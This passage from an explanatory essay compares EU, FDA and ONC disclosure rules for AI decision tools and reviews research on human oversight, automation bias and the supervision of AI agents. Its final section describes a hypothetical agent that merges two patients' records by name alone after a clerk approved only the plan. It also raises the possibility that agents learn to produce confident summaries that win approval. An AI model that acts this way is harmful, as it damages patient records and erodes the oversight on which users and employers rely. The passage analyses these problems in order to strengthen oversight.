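Developers of general-purpose language models may not know what people will use the models for. A company that turns such a system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and must write the instructions. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider's duty to help that company includes telling it about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

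### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The FDA issued the latest version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier.

To be exempt, software must support health professionals and must not analyse medical images, so the skin classifier would not qualify. The software must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

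The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends identifying the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A National Law Review article also lists data quality, limitations and patient-specific information.

A company can still sell software that fails this test, but the FDA regulates it as a device. If a doctor can't check the software's recommendations, the company has to satisfy the FDA instead. London, who thinks good testing can justify an opaque model, might find this division reasonable. But a doctor can't learn from FDA clearance alone which of her patients the software handles badly.

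Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that software for time-critical decisions may also fail the test, because the professional may be unable to review the basis in time. According to another National Law Review article, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Both points fit the evidence. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and pathologists leaned more on a model's estimate when they were short of time. But Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A sepsis alert, for example, calls for urgent treatment, but a doctor usually has a few minutes to read the chart.

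Independent review works best when the software gives reasons a doctor can check against what she knows. She would probably object if a pneumonia model listed asthma as a reason for low risk, but the care-needs score's reasons would have looked sensible to her.

### The source attributes in US health records

The US rule came closest to the Model Facts label that Sendak and colleagues proposed for hospital risk scores. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including:

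- the tool's developer and funder
- the purpose and the patients it was meant for
- any risks and limitations that the developer knew about
- its training data
- its results in validation tests, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it

The information had to be in plain language and no more than a link away, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association. The attributes also covered uses outside the tool's scope and whether the tool used certain demographic, social and health-status data.

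ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published on 28 October, abolished the requirement. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives the end date as 28 December 2026. Developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools ends the same day. After objections, ONC kept many of the other certification criteria it had proposed to remove, but it went ahead with this change.

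ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the earlier proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

Both reasons are plausible, and the Model Facts label faces the same doubts. But the reports of low use came from the companies that had to supply the information. A label can also be useful when no doctor reads it. If a hospital's purchasing team had read that a score predicted cost, it could have asked for a different one.

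Hospitals can still ask for contract terms that give them the information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that many commenters warned that deregulation would leave health-care providers to check products and negotiate for features themselves. A large university hospital may manage this, but a small rural one probably has less expertise and bargaining power.

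### Which blind spots the three rules reveal

The table applies the rules to the five kinds of blind spot from the skin check. It assumes that companies disclose what each rule expressly mentions and no more.

| Blind spot | EU instructions for use | FDA's independent review | US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing input | Partly, because providers describe input data only where appropriate | Yes, from the required inputs | Partly, because only certain kinds of input are named |
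| A target that stands in for something else | Only if the provider lists it as a limitation | Only if the account of development states it | Only if the description of the output or training data states it |
| Cases unlike the training cases | Partly, from performance by group and any details of training data | Largely, from the patient population and data sources | Largely, from the intended population and training data |
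| Faulty input data | General causes, but perhaps not a fault in today's case | Partly, from data quality and patient-specific information | Only as a known risk |
| A threshold that weighs errors differently from the user | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden |

The rules deal best with unfamiliar cases and worst with targets and thresholds. A supplier could truthfully describe its tool's output as "risk of sepsis" even if the developers had counted only the sepsis that staff recognised and billed for. An alarm's accuracy figure depends on a threshold, but a user can't work out from the figure how the supplier weighed missed cases against false alarms.

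Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring two sentences. For the first Epic model at the University of Michigan, the sentences might have read: "This score predicts sepsis that clinicians recognised and recorded for billing. At a threshold of 6, about one flagged patient in eight has sepsis." A nurse could read them in a few seconds, but researchers would still need to test whether they changed her decisions.

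### Can people do what these laws expect of them?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, doubts that better information would make such laws work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies assume. He also thinks the policies are harmful because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use. When it fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved its output, though she had little chance of catching the mistake.

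For example, an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director. He made the final mistake, but other people had chosen the automatic mode, the two-week-old standby procedure and his training.

Green wants the agency to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

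Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly argues that the human review some US states require can become "procedural theater". In his research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and users then missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use, which a test on their first day would not show.

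Those who defend human discretion reply that an official owes something to the people her decision affects. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that operators have a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high. An operator who fails to check easily available contrary evidence may be negligent. One who sees it and follows the machine anyway has handed over a judgment that was hers to make. On this view, people's frequent failures at the job are a reason to help them do it better.

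Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. They also propose two design aids: reflection machines, which prompt the operator to examine her reasoning, and defeaters, which give her reasons to doubt the recommendation.

Some of the evidence they cite supports their belief that design can help. In a 1992 simulator study, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. Pilots' ability to resist the mistake therefore varied with the type of checklist, though the study did not test reflection machines or defeaters.

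The two sides are closer than they seem. The Colorado child-welfare trial, which tracked what happened to the children, produced roughly the kind of evidence Green wants from an agency. But the trial covered only one county and one tool, and the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not anyone has run such a trial.

### When reviewers know that the work came from AI

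Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware that they may rely on a machine too much. An experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus* suggests that they can also rely on it too little. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI* that education experts reviewed recommended grades for the same student work. The researchers told some experts that the grades came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader.

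When the recommended grade was harsher than the one they would have given, experts raised it more if they believed it came from an AI. Parker reports a fairness gap 22% larger in the AI group, but doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it or say which group's final grades were more accurate. The experts may have raised the supposed AI grades too much, or deferred too much to a harsh colleague.

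Logg and colleagues found that the label made people follow advice more, but it made little difference in an experiment with physicians. The effect probably depends on the task, so a general warning about automation bias could push some reviewers further in the wrong direction. For example, the graders who already corrected the AI more might correct it even more.

Parker suggests hiding the source of a recommendation until the reviewer has made her own judgment, which would keep the label from affecting that judgment. But the reviewer would need to learn the source before settling any disagreement, because she can't consider a model's blind spots if she doesn't know a model was involved.

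### What overseers of AI agents would need

All three rules fit best when a system produces a score or recommendation and a person then decides. An AI agent works through many steps by itself, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this makes oversight much harder. The user has to judge each step as an expert would and know the agent's goal, past actions and planned next steps, but agents produce this information faster than people can read it.

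Frequent requests for approval also wear users down until they stop paying close attention. Meanwhile, users get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. Suppose a hospital clerk approves a plan to "merge duplicate patient records". The agent then matches records by name alone and merges the records of two women named Maria Lopez. The clerk approved a sensible plan but never saw the matching rule. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would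 do.

They propose several kinds of help, some for developers to build and some for employers to organise:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's, and answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent stops before consequential steps, and groups related smaller ones so that the user can review them together.
- Employers monitor the quality of review, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many the user catches.
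- Users take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Employers choose reviewers who have the right expertise and no stake in approving the output.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they did not test these measures together, and similar measures have had mixed results. Recording an answer first did not help doctors resist the failing heart-sound AI. If users disagree with an agent less often, they may have stopped thinking, or the agent may have improved.

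An employer can distinguish these two cases better with planted errors, because it knows the right answers. But a reviewer who catches only half of all errors has about a 19% chance of catching at least four out of five planted ones, so an employer would need results from many sessions before drawing conclusions about one person. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge performance.

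They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations may not solve the problem, because a tired user may not read them, and explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust.

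Others expect developers to train agents so well that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that poor oversight could damage the training. If a company counts approvals as signs of success, tired users who approve confident summaries will teach the agent to produce more of them. This risk is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

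*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every action. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and requiring fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. This would let people save their attention for the decisions that need it. But an agent that completes 300 similar actions without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 1%, and its success at merging records would be weak evidence of how well it deletes them.
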